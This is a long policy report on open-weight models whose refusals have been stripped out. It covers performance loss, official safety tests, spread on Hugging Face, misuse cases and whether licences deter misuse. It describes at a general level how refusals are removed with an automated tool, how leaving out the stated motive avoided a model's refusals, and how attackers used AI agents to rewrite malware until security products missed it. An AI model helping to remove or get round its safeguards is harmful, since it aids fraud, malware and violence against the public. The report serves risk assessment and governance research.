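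One comparison did test correctness, using a stripped version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B that had been downloaded about 216,000 times. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to medicine, the original scored 84.4% and the stripped version 83.8%, a difference small enough to be noise. On TruthfulQA, where the popular answer to each question is a misconception, the stripped version did clearly worse, scoring 35% to the original's 40% on one form of the test and 51% to 58% on another.

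Arditi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2024 in the models they tested. Scores changed little on most exams but fell more on TruthfulQA. Nobody has established why. The alteration may make a model more agreeable and so more likely to repeat common beliefs. Correcting a misconception may also have something in common with refusing, so that damage to one affects the other. The publisher of the stripped Qwen model calls its own method crude, and a more careful method might do less damage, but people were using the crude version.

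For an attacker, the kind of loss matters more than the amount. A model's tendency to repeat myths won't bother someone who wants persuasive disinformation, but it is a bigger problem for someone who relies on the model for facts that are hard to check.

Neither exam involves long tasks, where small losses can add up. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model with a 97% chance of getting each step right finishes the job 54% of the time. If removing the refusals lowers that chance to 96%, the model finishes 44% of the time. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why a loss of less than one point on an exam doesn't guarantee that a stripped model will be nearly as good at a long attack.

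Removing refusals may reduce performance more in the largest models. Tech Against Terrorism describes removal at that scale as uncertain and often damaging to performance, although researchers have demonstrated it on Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Most of the evidence that removal barely affects performance comes from models small enough to run at home.

### What the official tests of GLM-5.2 leave out

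Government testers mostly examine models as the developers release them. For example, CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 measured both willingness and ability in some detail but did not cover the version with its refusals removed.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to help with hacking by writing 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. The testers then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which are technical problems with no stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused, in sessions of up to 300 turns.

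GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks, even before anyone modified its refusals, but it was only moderately capable of completing them. It collected 21.4% of the ExploitBench markers, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of that detail was correct.

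CAISI states that it did not test any version of a model with its trained refusals removed. It calls its results on safeguards a "lower bound" because they show how easily people can misuse the model through prompts alone. Removing the refusals could not increase compliance on the exploit tasks, where the model already refused nothing, but it could increase compliance greatly on the 30 openly malicious requests.

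SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested the same model, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

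The wording of the tasks probably explains most of the apparent contradiction between the two sets of hacking results. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, while SaferAI was comparing the models' capabilities, and capability tests usually set a problem without mentioning a victim. CAISI also found no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2 problems of that sort. Similarly, in the terrorism pilot, changing the stated purpose greatly changed compliance even though the technical content stayed the same. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse largely because of how a request sounds. If so, a hacker could avoid many refusals by leaving out the motive, without needing a stripped model.

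The biology results are harder to reconcile, because the findings from CAISI imply that GLM-5.2 refused at least some of CAISI's biology questions. SaferAI's tasks may have been milder, and the way each organisation ran the model could also matter. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, and it warns that tests through a hosted service may give different results, particularly for safeguards.

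A direct test would measure both the compliance and the ability of a model whose refusals have been removed. OpenAI came close in 2025 when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm before releasing it. Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer of an advanced open-weight model to try removing the model's refusals and publish the results. In July 2026 it said it knew of no major release that had come with such a test. The results published for a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals came from a competitor, Anthropic, five weeks after the weights became public.

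## How far do stripped models spread, and who uses them?

Stripped models spread mainly through copying. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a 2026 study for the AI security company 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues found 3,471 original stripped models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Use is much harder to trace, because a model running on a private machine sends no usage data to anyone.

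### From producer to user

Several parties usually handle a stripped model before it reaches its end users. A producer removes the refusals from a developer's released weights and posts the result. A redistributor compresses that version and posts the smaller file from a different account. A programmer may then build the compressed copy into an application, such as a chatbot, whose users may not know which model it runs.

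Compression stores each weight less precisely. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Producers favour models with around 7 billion parameters. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion.

The team searched Hugging Face for words that producers tend to use, in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had posted. They found 17,727 pages, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted, rejecting about 30% as irrelevant. The team did not check its decisions against human judgement or measure how often it was wrong. The totals count pages, so if two people strip the same model and post their results, the number of originals rises by two.

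Producing and copying stripped models are mostly separate activities. Garcia and colleagues identified at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) had posted a single model. Copying is far more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest takes requests from the public. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Only 6% of those are stripped, so its owner probably didn't seek out stripped models.

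Each original has about 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about two.

Making originals has also become easier. Removing refusals required some knowledge of how a language model works internally until late 2025, when a programmer released a tool that automates it. Producers posted about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. NPR reported a similar rise in Hugging Face's listings, from about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026.

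The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of the originals in early 2026, and people made the other roughly 155 a month in other ways or without naming their method. That is still well above the earlier average of 89 a month, which covers nearly two years, so production may have been climbing before the tool appeared.

Producers seem to work on whatever models are popular. Chinese models made up 1% of the new pages in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed near half since then. Most of these models are from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 10a Labs team attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability, not to a special interest in Chinese models. If that is right, producers will probably strip each popular new open-weight model, whoever develops it.

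### Why copies matter more than originals

Programmers mostly use stripped models that are easy to install. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the number of new applications built on stripped models grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before a tool appeared that multiplied the number of original stripped models. The speedup coincided with the growth of a registry that lets people install a compressed model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

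Matching dates don't prove that the registry caused the growth, but the surge in originals came later, so it can't have started it. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of models, which the registry offers by default, even though thousands of alternatives exist. A new stripped model that nobody has compressed or listed may therefore get little use.

Copies also make a stripped model harder to get rid of. Suppose that hosting platforms try to remove a model with the average number of copies, so that there are 3.4 postings including the original. Suppose also that each posting has a 90% chance of being found and removed, whatever happens to the others. The chance of removing all of them is 0.9 to the power of 3.4, or about 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that at least one survives. For *n* postings:

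chance that at least one survives = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The 90% removal rate is a generous assumption. The table shows how the result changes with the number of postings and with an even higher removal rate. The last row refers to a stripped model that a company commissioned and that redistributors copied 73 times.

| Postings | What they represent | Chance of survival at 90% removal | Chance of survival at 99% removal |
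|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An original that nobody copied | 10% | 1% |
| 3.4 | The average original and its copies | 30% | 3% |
| 10.4 | The average for the most-copied producer described above | 67% | 10% |
| 74 | The commissioned model and its copies | Over 99.9% | 52% |

The models that people copy most are thus the hardest to remove, and one surviving file is enough for somebody to start copying again.

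Assuming that each removal is independent is unrealistic and may exaggerate the problem. A platform that finds one copy can search for the rest, and closing a large redistributor's account removes hundreds of copies at once. The second-largest account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the 10a Labs team collected its data. If a model's postings were either all removed or all kept, copying would give no protection and the chance of survival would stay at 10%. Garcia and colleagues write that copies of that account's models persist elsewhere, but they don't report how many they found.

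On the other hand, the example ignores reposting and assumes that every platform tries equally hard. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for 11,598 "uncensored" models from Hugging Face on five smaller platforms and found 3,826 of them (33%) on at least one. Hugging Face has no control over those copies or over private ones. If one in 10,000 of the 216,000 downloads of the stripped Qwen3.5-27B led to a repost, there would be about 22 reposts.

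Even if every stripped copy disappeared, people could make new ones from the original weights. The developer of the automation tool told NPR about efforts to keep the tool available in case platforms take stripped models down.

### What the download figures count

Lin and colleagues report that one model in their census had more than 19 million downloads, but it is not a stripped model.

The researchers inferred whether a model was uncensored from the models and datasets used to make it. Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in mid-2024, too many to test individually, and many descriptions leave out whether a model has safeguards. But a model fine-tuned from an uncensored one, or on a dataset with the refusals deleted, is probably uncensored too. The researchers collected 17,104 candidate models and 1,309 datasets and linked each one to those it came from. They labelled some from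 their descriptions, then trained software to label the rest from the descriptions and links.

The software matched the researchers' existing labels about 99% of the time, but those labels were based on what publishers had written, so the team also tested a sample of models with 55 harmful prompts. The 84 models labelled uncensored answered 69% of the prompts without using any phrase from a list of refusals, compared with 23% for the 22 models labelled censored. The labels therefore reflect a real difference in behaviour. The 69% may be too low, because this method counts an answer that complies with hedging as a refusal.

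Disclaimers caused some of the software's mistakes. Publishers of ordinary models also warn about unpredictable output, and the software sometimes classified these models as uncensored because of the warning. One example was Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which had been through safety training.

The census's definition matters more than these errors. Lin and colleagues counted any model without working safeguards, including base models that never had refusals. The model with more than 19 million downloads is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral published in 2023. Seven of the ten most downloaded models in the census are, like this one, original releases with nothing removed. Those seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the census, which total about 179 million based on the average of 15,461 per model.

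The census is therefore a poor guide to how many people download stripped models, but it is better evidence of how often the models are copied. About 75% of its models were compressed versions of others, as were 66% of the pages in the 10a Labs data, which exclude models that never had refusals. The two teams used different definitions, but both found that copies far outnumber originals. Their totals overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many models twice.

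Even an accurate download count doesn't show how many people use a model. An automated system may download the same file each time it starts, and one person can download a file once and share it with a thousand others. The average number of downloads per model is also misleading, because only about 8% of the models in the census had more than 10,000. Download figures roughly rank models by popularity, but they don't distinguish a teenager who tries a model for an evening from a fraudster who uses it every day.

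### What people build

Applications are better evidence of purpose, since their makers usually describe what they are for. The 10a Labs team found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing tools 16% each. The team classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that included tools for hacking, fraud and malware, but also tools for any other content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous.

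Lin and colleagues found far fewer malicious applications. Two security professionals spent seven days reading the descriptions and code of GitHub projects and identified 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these (6%) to be malicious, 11 for sexual role-play and three for sexual stories. None was for hacking or fraud. Most of the other applications had benign purposes.

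Classifier error could explain some of the difference between 25% and 6%, since the 10a Labs team relied on a single pass by an AI classifier. But if only 6% of its 1,643 applications were really malicious, the classifier would have had to misjudge about one in five of the rest to arrive at 411, which would be a high error rate. Differences between the two searches probably explain part of the gap. Lin's team searched GitHub for the names of models, while the 10a Labs team also searched for kinds of application, which may have brought in more hacking tools. The 10a Labs data also run about eight months later. The 25% is best read as a rough estimate for one deliberately broad search, not as the share of all users with bad intentions.

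Few of these applications seem popular. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. One developer's hacking assistant had 201 stars, and the same developer's malware generator had 25. A star shows only interest, and a little-used tool can still do damage if a few capable criminals use it.

People can use a stripped model without installing anything. At least 110 of the applications connect to the messaging service Telegram, where users write to a bot. Others run as websites. Lin and colleagues collected 853 sites advertising uncensored AI services, and could confirm uncensored models behind 52 of them. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers drew partly on two directories that list only sexual chatbots, so the real share of sexual services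 is probably lower. About a quarter of the open models behind the sites had licences that forbid commercial use.

One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. It ran two uncensored models under names that hid their origin. Journalists found that some of its prompts described child sexual abuse. The service had rules against such prompts and began to remove them, but some users reworded theirs to get around the rules. This is among the clearest documented cases of misuse of uncensored models, and researchers could document it because it took place on a shared service rather than on private machines.

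A stripped model offers much less secrecy when it is run as a service, because the operator can see what customers ask. But an operator who advertises freedom from restrictions has little reason to look.

### What people say on forums

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums where criminals trade tools and advice. Among 16,106 listings, they found 32 about uncensored models. About 20 of these advertised applications, including services for writing malicious code. In the others, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative to the malicious chatbots sold on such forums. This saves money and prevents a seller from seeing the user's requests.

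Listings are advertisements, so sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. One malicious chatbot was advertised as running on GPT-J-6B, a small base model from 2021 that was weak even in 2023. The 32 listings show that some criminals know about these models and recommend them to each other, but not that anyone made a working attack with one. They may also understate the interest, since careful criminals have good reason to talk in private channels that researchers can't search.

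NPR collected a few more examples. In a pro-ISIS chat room, somebody claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was referred to the automation tool. Several accounts on X said they had made pornography with stripped models. These are all people's own claims. The one from the chat room may have been a boast, and "uncensored" could equally describe a model that never had refusals.

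### How many attacks involved a stripped model?

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker contains more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). The cases involved at least 11 AI tools. The organisation links them to more than 70 deaths, though these might have happened without AI.

The organisation does not break these figures down by tool, so the number of cases that involved a stripped model is unknown. It would be wrong to cite all 30 as evidence of what stripped models do, because several well-documented cases involved ordinary chatbots. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports the organisation's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025.

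Other cases show how little a police report may reveal:

- The AI Incident Database names ChatGPT as the alleged tool of a Tunisian man accused of planning an attack on the Louvre in 2026. He denies planning one and says that he was curious.
- GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, lists three incidents from 2025. They are an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland, and a homemade bomb that a man threw onto subway tracks in New York. The man in New York claimed that he had "used AI" to help make it.
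- In *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, describes a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026. The police allege that the teenager may have used AI in planning a school attack, but most details are still secret.

None of these accounts identifies a stripped model. GNET also considers it difficult to determine what difference AI made in the three incidents it describes. A suspect may have asked a chatbot for something that was already in a search engine's first results, or may have ignored the answer. To measure AI's effect, investigators would need the conversation and some idea of what the suspect knew beforehand.

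The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attackers avoid stripped models, because their use is harder to detect. Police may find a closed-model conversation on the suspect's phone or get it from the company, but when a stripped model is run at home, they have only the suspect's own devices to search. For example, if 100 plotters used closed models and 20 used stripped ones, and police could identify the tool in half of the closed cases but only a tenth of the stripped ones, they would record 50 closed cases and two stripped ones. Stripped models would seem 25 times rarer than closed ones, when they were really five times rarer.

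Those numbers are invented, and the same reasoning can't establish that there are hidden cases just because none are known. Cases also take time to become public, and stripped models only became so plentiful after late 2025. The public record neither shows that stripped models have contributed to an attack nor rules it out.

Some experts would expect terrorists to use stripped models eventually. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorist organisations will rely mostly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms instead of building their own advanced systems. A stripped model fits that description, but so does ChatGPT, which needs no setup. For a plotter who can get answers from ChatGPT by claiming to be a researcher, the main attraction of a stripped model would be privacy.

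### What a company can see on its own service

Misuse of closed models is much better documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and hacking. The attackers used several Claude models, all with their refusals intact.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It built a system in which AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer could. In one intrusion, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

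Anthropic also describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The attackers also stole victims' keys for AI services, and one used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack others. Account checks have limited effect against this because the account belongs to an innocent customer.

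These cases suggest that a serious attacker doesn't need a stripped model. The attackers got extensive help from closed models despite refusals and monitoring. They may have preferred Claude because it was more capable than the open-weight models of the time, or because they didn't have to run a large model themselves. If so, some will switch as open-weight models improve. Anthropic notes that anyone can already download software that organises AI agents to carry out much the same kind of attack.

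The report is this detailed because Anthropic had access to its own service. If the Russian group had run a stripped model on its own machines, victims could still have found the malware and the phishing pages. Microsoft, for example, had described in July 2026 how the group attacked hotel guests through the wifi. But no company would have held a record of the requests, cut the group off or passed the evidence to the authorities. Investigators might not have learned that AI was rewriting the malware.

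We therefore can't conclude that closed models are the greater danger just because Anthropic reports many cases and there are few for stripped models. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and it says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones. A report on how it catches criminals is also good publicity for its closed models. The cases do show that people misuse capable models for serious crimes when they can, and stripped models are unlikely to be an exception.

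Better evidence is possible because local use can leave traces. A seized computer may still contain the model file, and some programs that run models save their conversations. If police recorded the exact model in each case, rather than only that a suspect had "used AI", researchers could count the cases that involved a stripped model.

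## Do stated terms change what users do?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a disclaimer on a released model reduces its misuse, partly because developers can't monitor private use (NPR report on WYSU's website, 2026).

A hosting platform could run part of the experiment by adding a warning to a random half of its pages for stripped models and comparing the download rates. That would show whether a warning discourages downloads, but the people it discouraged might only have been curious. Counting misuse requires seeing the requests, which only an inference provider, a company that runs the model for customers, can do. It could randomly assign new customers differently worded terms and compare how often each group broke them.

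Even supporters of behavioural-use licences don't claim to have measured their effect. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, write that the effectiveness and limits of these licences need further research. The team runs a website that generates such licences, so it had an incentive to report any good results.

That leaves indirect evidence, which consists of records of people breaking licence terms, one famous leak, and experiments with warnings in other fields.

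### Commercial services that ignore licences

The most direct evidence comes from web services that advertise uncensored AI. Lin and colleagues checked the licences of the 98 uncensored models they had found in use at 52 of these services. The licences of 25 models (25.5%) barred commercial use, and 25 of the services (48%) used at least one of these models.

The second figure may be too high. The researchers treated all 52 services as commercial, but by their own count 15 were free to use. If all 15 were among the 25, only ten services were charging for models they had no right to sell. A free site can still earn money from advertising, so the true number of breaches is between ten and 25.

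A breach rate also doesn't measure how many operators the terms deterred. To estimate that, we would need to know which models operators would have chosen if none had restricted commercial use. About 3% of the licensed models on Hugging Face have a non-commercial licence, compared with 25.5% of the uncensored models these services used. This comparison is rough, because role-play models may carry such licences more often than average, but it gives no sign that operators were avoiding models with these licences.

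Commercial breaches of a model's licence are some evidence of how seriously users take terms, though they differ from using a model to hurt someone. A web service takes payments and operates in public, so a licensor could find and sue it far more easily than someone who uses a model at home. If many operators ignore the terms anyway, a private user has even less reason to worry about them.

Finding a breach still takes work. The role-play service that renamed its two uncensored models made them harder to connect with their licences. Lin's team identified the models used by 30 of the 52 services by monitoring network traffic while each service generated text. A volunteer who publishes a model is unlikely to do this for every website that might be using it.

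### How licence terms get lost

Many users never see a model's terms because other people drop them before the model reaches those users. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for applications that named popular models, then analysed the code to confirm that each application loaded the model. In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, a type that often restricts use, and the application had a permissive one.

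The table compares how often applications kept the model's type of licence with how common that type is among application licences in general.

| Type of licence on the model | Applications that kept the type | Share of all application licences |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft (derivatives must stay open) | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 1.7% | 0.5% |
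| AI-specific, often with use restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Programmers seem to choose a permissive licence by habit, whatever the model's licence requires. Among the restrictive types, compliance is highest for copyleft, which the researchers attribute to a group of developers committed to sharing. Copyleft has been a cause in open-source software for decades, with supporters who know the rules and complain when others break them. Behavioural-use licences have no comparable following. Copyleft may also have little influence of its own, if people who already like it choose both their models and their licences accordingly.

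The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under a compatibility table from the European Commission, designed for ordinary software, the rate is only 3.2%. Most of the gap comes from AI-specific licences, which the European table doesn't cover. Without those conflicts, the researchers' own count falls to about 5% of the links.

Whether to include them is debatable. Jewitt's team reads AI-specific licences as requiring every application to pass on the model's terms, even if the application's own code is under another licence. But many of these applications probably contain no weights and fetch the model from Hugging Face, where its licence is still displayed. The 35.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many programmers a court would find at fault. It better indicates how often people could use a model through an application without seeing the model's terms.

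Carelessness probably explains more of this than defiance. In 86.4% of the conflicts, the programmer could have complied by choosing a different licence for the application. A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined permissive licences, whose conditions are easy to meet. A publisher mainly has to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Yet 95.8% of the permissively labelled models lacked the text. Among applications built on models that had both the text and the notice, only 5.75% preserved the notice.

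Programmers evidently know how to follow these rules, since 74.2% of the applications included their own licence text and copyright notice. But on Hugging Face, a licence is often just a label that someone picks from a list. If people overlook a condition that takes no effort to meet, we can't expect many to study a list of forbidden uses.

Licence terms usually carry over when one model is made from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models on Hugging Face and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, mostly from a restrictive licence to a looser one. Models under Google's Gemma terms most often became Apache or MIT models. A model that has been fine-tuned, stripped of its refusals and then compressed is three steps from the original. If each step carried the same 15% chance of a licence change, there would be about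 a 61% chance that the licence never changed along the way.

Warnings may be easier to lose than licences, because a licence label is a single field that a publisher can easily copy, while someone has to decide to keep a paragraph about risks. The same study found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that around 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase showing that software generated them. The researchers measured the cards' length but didn't track warnings separately.

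Often the original page never mentioned any rules on use, so there are none to lose. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable-use policy, which lists what users may not do. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but their model cards and licences don't mention it, so a user could read everything on a Qwen page without learning that the policy exists.

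The warnings that do appear are often too vague to act on. Chae and colleagues give the example of a statement that a model "may generate harmful content", without any explanation of how anyone tested the model or when its safeguards fail. A company deciding whether to put the model in a product for teenagers learns very little from such a warning.

AI agents now do some of this reuse, and how they treat licences depends a good deal on their instructions. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) measured how often agents broke licence terms in a web-development task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro broke them 39.6% of the time with neutral instructions and 10.0% of the time when told to respect intellectual property. When told to ignore licensing, Anthropic's Opus still improved, from 38.3% to 19.6%, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to licences, while the open-weight Llama-4-Maverick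 got worse, from 45.0% to 52.1%. For some agents, then, a timely reminder matters more than the wording of the licence. The test concerned copyright, and an agent that respects copyright won't necessarily respect a ban on harmful uses.

### Nobody is in a position to check

Terms would have more effect if people expected someone to notice a breach. McDuff and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that tools for tracking whether users obey behavioural-use clauses are "severely lacking". They describe how open-source projects look for violations through code-scanning software, manual review and complaints from the community. A scanner can detect that a program includes a model under a behavioural-use licence, but not whether someone is using the program for tutoring or harassment.

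Copying makes the problem worse. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026) studied ordinary software and found that licence breaches are prevalent where people copy code between projects, which typically leaves no trace. A renamed file of model weights is similarly hard to trace.

McDuff and colleagues hope that fingerprints and watermarks will help. A fingerprint is a hidden pattern of behaviour that lets a developer recognise its own model, and a watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's output. Either might let a licensor identify the model behind a public website without monitoring its traffic, but would not reveal what a person does in private unless the output later appears in public.

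Behavioural-use licences are still spreading. The McDuff team's website generated more than 300 of them in 14 months, most often research-only versions. In 2025, such licences covered 12.1% of the Hugging Face models with a stated licence, while open-source licences covered 61.5%. These figures suggest that publishers want to state conditions, but they do not measure whether users follow them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models (2024)* described use restrictions on open models as hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore.

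### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a stricter control than written terms with LLaMA, the language model it announced in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta said it would approve them case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications, somebody posted a link to the complete model on the forum 4chan (Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* gives the date). Copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, and somebody asked Meta to add the link to its own project page on GitHub.

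In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse. Their letter, *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023), raised concerns about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Hawley's office, says the company's vetting and safeguards appeared "minimal".

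Better vetting would have helped, but it has to succeed with every recipient. Suppose that each approved person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the model, whatever the others do. For *n* recipients:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights to the public, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. The 0.1% figure is invented, but the example shows why screening suits a small trial among trusted testers better than a release to a whole research community.

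Screening can delay a model's spread, and a developer could use that time to find serious problems before a wider release. Meta's screening delayed it by about a week. The screening may also have kept out people who didn't want to break the rules, since anyone who followed the 4chan link could have known that Meta hadn't approved them.

The gates on Hugging Face are usually much weaker than Meta's, but *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how they can collect users' contact details. This gives the publisher a list of people who accepted the terms, which could be useful in a dispute. But if everyone receives an identical file, the publisher can't tell from the list who leaked it.

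### Warnings that people see in the act

Researchers in other fields have tested whether warnings deter people from breaking rules. None of these experiments involved an AI model, so they are only analogies.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on AI-generated advice, summarises earlier research on warning design. A warning works only if people notice it, understand it and consider it relevant to their decision, and they may discount it when the material around it seems useful. That research is about people who might rely on bad advice. Someone who wants to misuse a model may understand a warning and still see no reason to stop.

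The closest experiments concern people who are already doing something wrong. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers for intruders to break into. Some intruders then saw a banner warning that unauthorised access was forbidden, and others saw no banner. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768. The banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave immediately or break in less often.

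In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) tested warnings by advertising a fake site for legal pornography featuring young-looking adults, as a stand-in for illegal images of children. Some people who clicked on the advertisement saw one of several warnings, chosen at random, and others saw none. Those who saw a warning were less likely to continue to the site.

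The British police have tried something similar with "booters", services that knock a website or a rival gamer offline for a small fee. From late 2017, the National Crime Agency bought advertisements on Google telling people who searched for these services that using them was illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. This was not a randomised experiment, so something else that changed in Britain at the same time may explain the difference.

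These studies suggest that warnings make some people stop, or at least cut their visit short. But the warnings had advantages that a line on a download page lacks. They reached people during the act or while they were shopping for the means to commit it, and they came from somebody who might be watching. An intruder knows that a computer's owner can log what happens on it, and searching Google for an attack service leaves a record that the police might obtain.

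Users see a model card only before the download, perhaps months before they ask for anything harmful. People who receive a copy from a friend, or use the model through an application, may never see it. Users also know that nobody is watching a model on a private machine. Unlike breaking into a computer, downloading a stripped model is not a crime in most places. A warning that a model "has no safeguards and may produce harmful content" may even attract people who want help with fraud.

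A hosted service could come much closer to the experiments by displaying a warning when a customer types a suspicious request, because the customer would know that the company could see the request. Operators of uncensored services seem to respond to scrutiny too. Lin and colleagues found that 11 of the 37 sexual role-play services hid their sexual prompts behind a switch that users had to turn on manually, which helps a site evade automated checks. These operators kept the content but made it harder to detect, and a warning backed by surveillance might lead some users to hide their activity in the same way.

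### Whom terms can reach

Some organisations take licence terms seriously, even terms they wrote themselves. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, first released Dolma, a large collection of training text, under a licence that restricted how it could be used. It later switched to a more permissive licence, which, according to McDuff and colleagues, enabled it to release its OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. An anonymous publisher would probably have ignored the conflict between the original licence and Apache 2.0.

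Terms can also deter legitimate users. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Lemley and Henderson (2024) doubt that developers of open-weight models can effectively control later use, but they also note researchers' complaints that such terms discourage safety work on released models. Scammers don't have a university's reputation to protect, but university staff do, and they may give up a useful test because a clause might forbid it.

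Careless programmers break terms because they don't read them, and many would probably comply if it were easy. Software that scans a project for licence conditions might improve their compliance more than a sternly worded licence would.

The people whom licence terms can influence are mostly not those who would use a stripped model for fraud, malware or terrorism. But behavioural-use licences also prohibit things that respectable organisations might do, such as giving automated medical advice or discriminating against job applicants. At a hospital or a large employer, auditors, employees or journalists may discover a breach, so a written restriction has some chance of changing a decision. A "research only" line might likewise keep a stripped model out of a bank's customer-service system.

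## Does a research-only statement have legal force?

A research-only statement is unlikely to decide any of the three kinds of court case in which it could come up. The original developer might sue the person who removed a model's refusals, a prosecutor or a victim might bring a case against whoever published the stripped model, or a user might stand trial for a crime committed with its help. The statement probably matters most in a case against the publisher, as one piece of evidence about what that person knew and intended.

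### Can the developer enforce its licence?

Permissive licences don't prohibit removing refusals, so breach of licence is mainly an issue for models such as Google's older Gemma family, whose terms ban circumventing safety filters. To sue, Google would need a copyright or contract claim. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Lemley and Henderson find both claims doubtful under American law.

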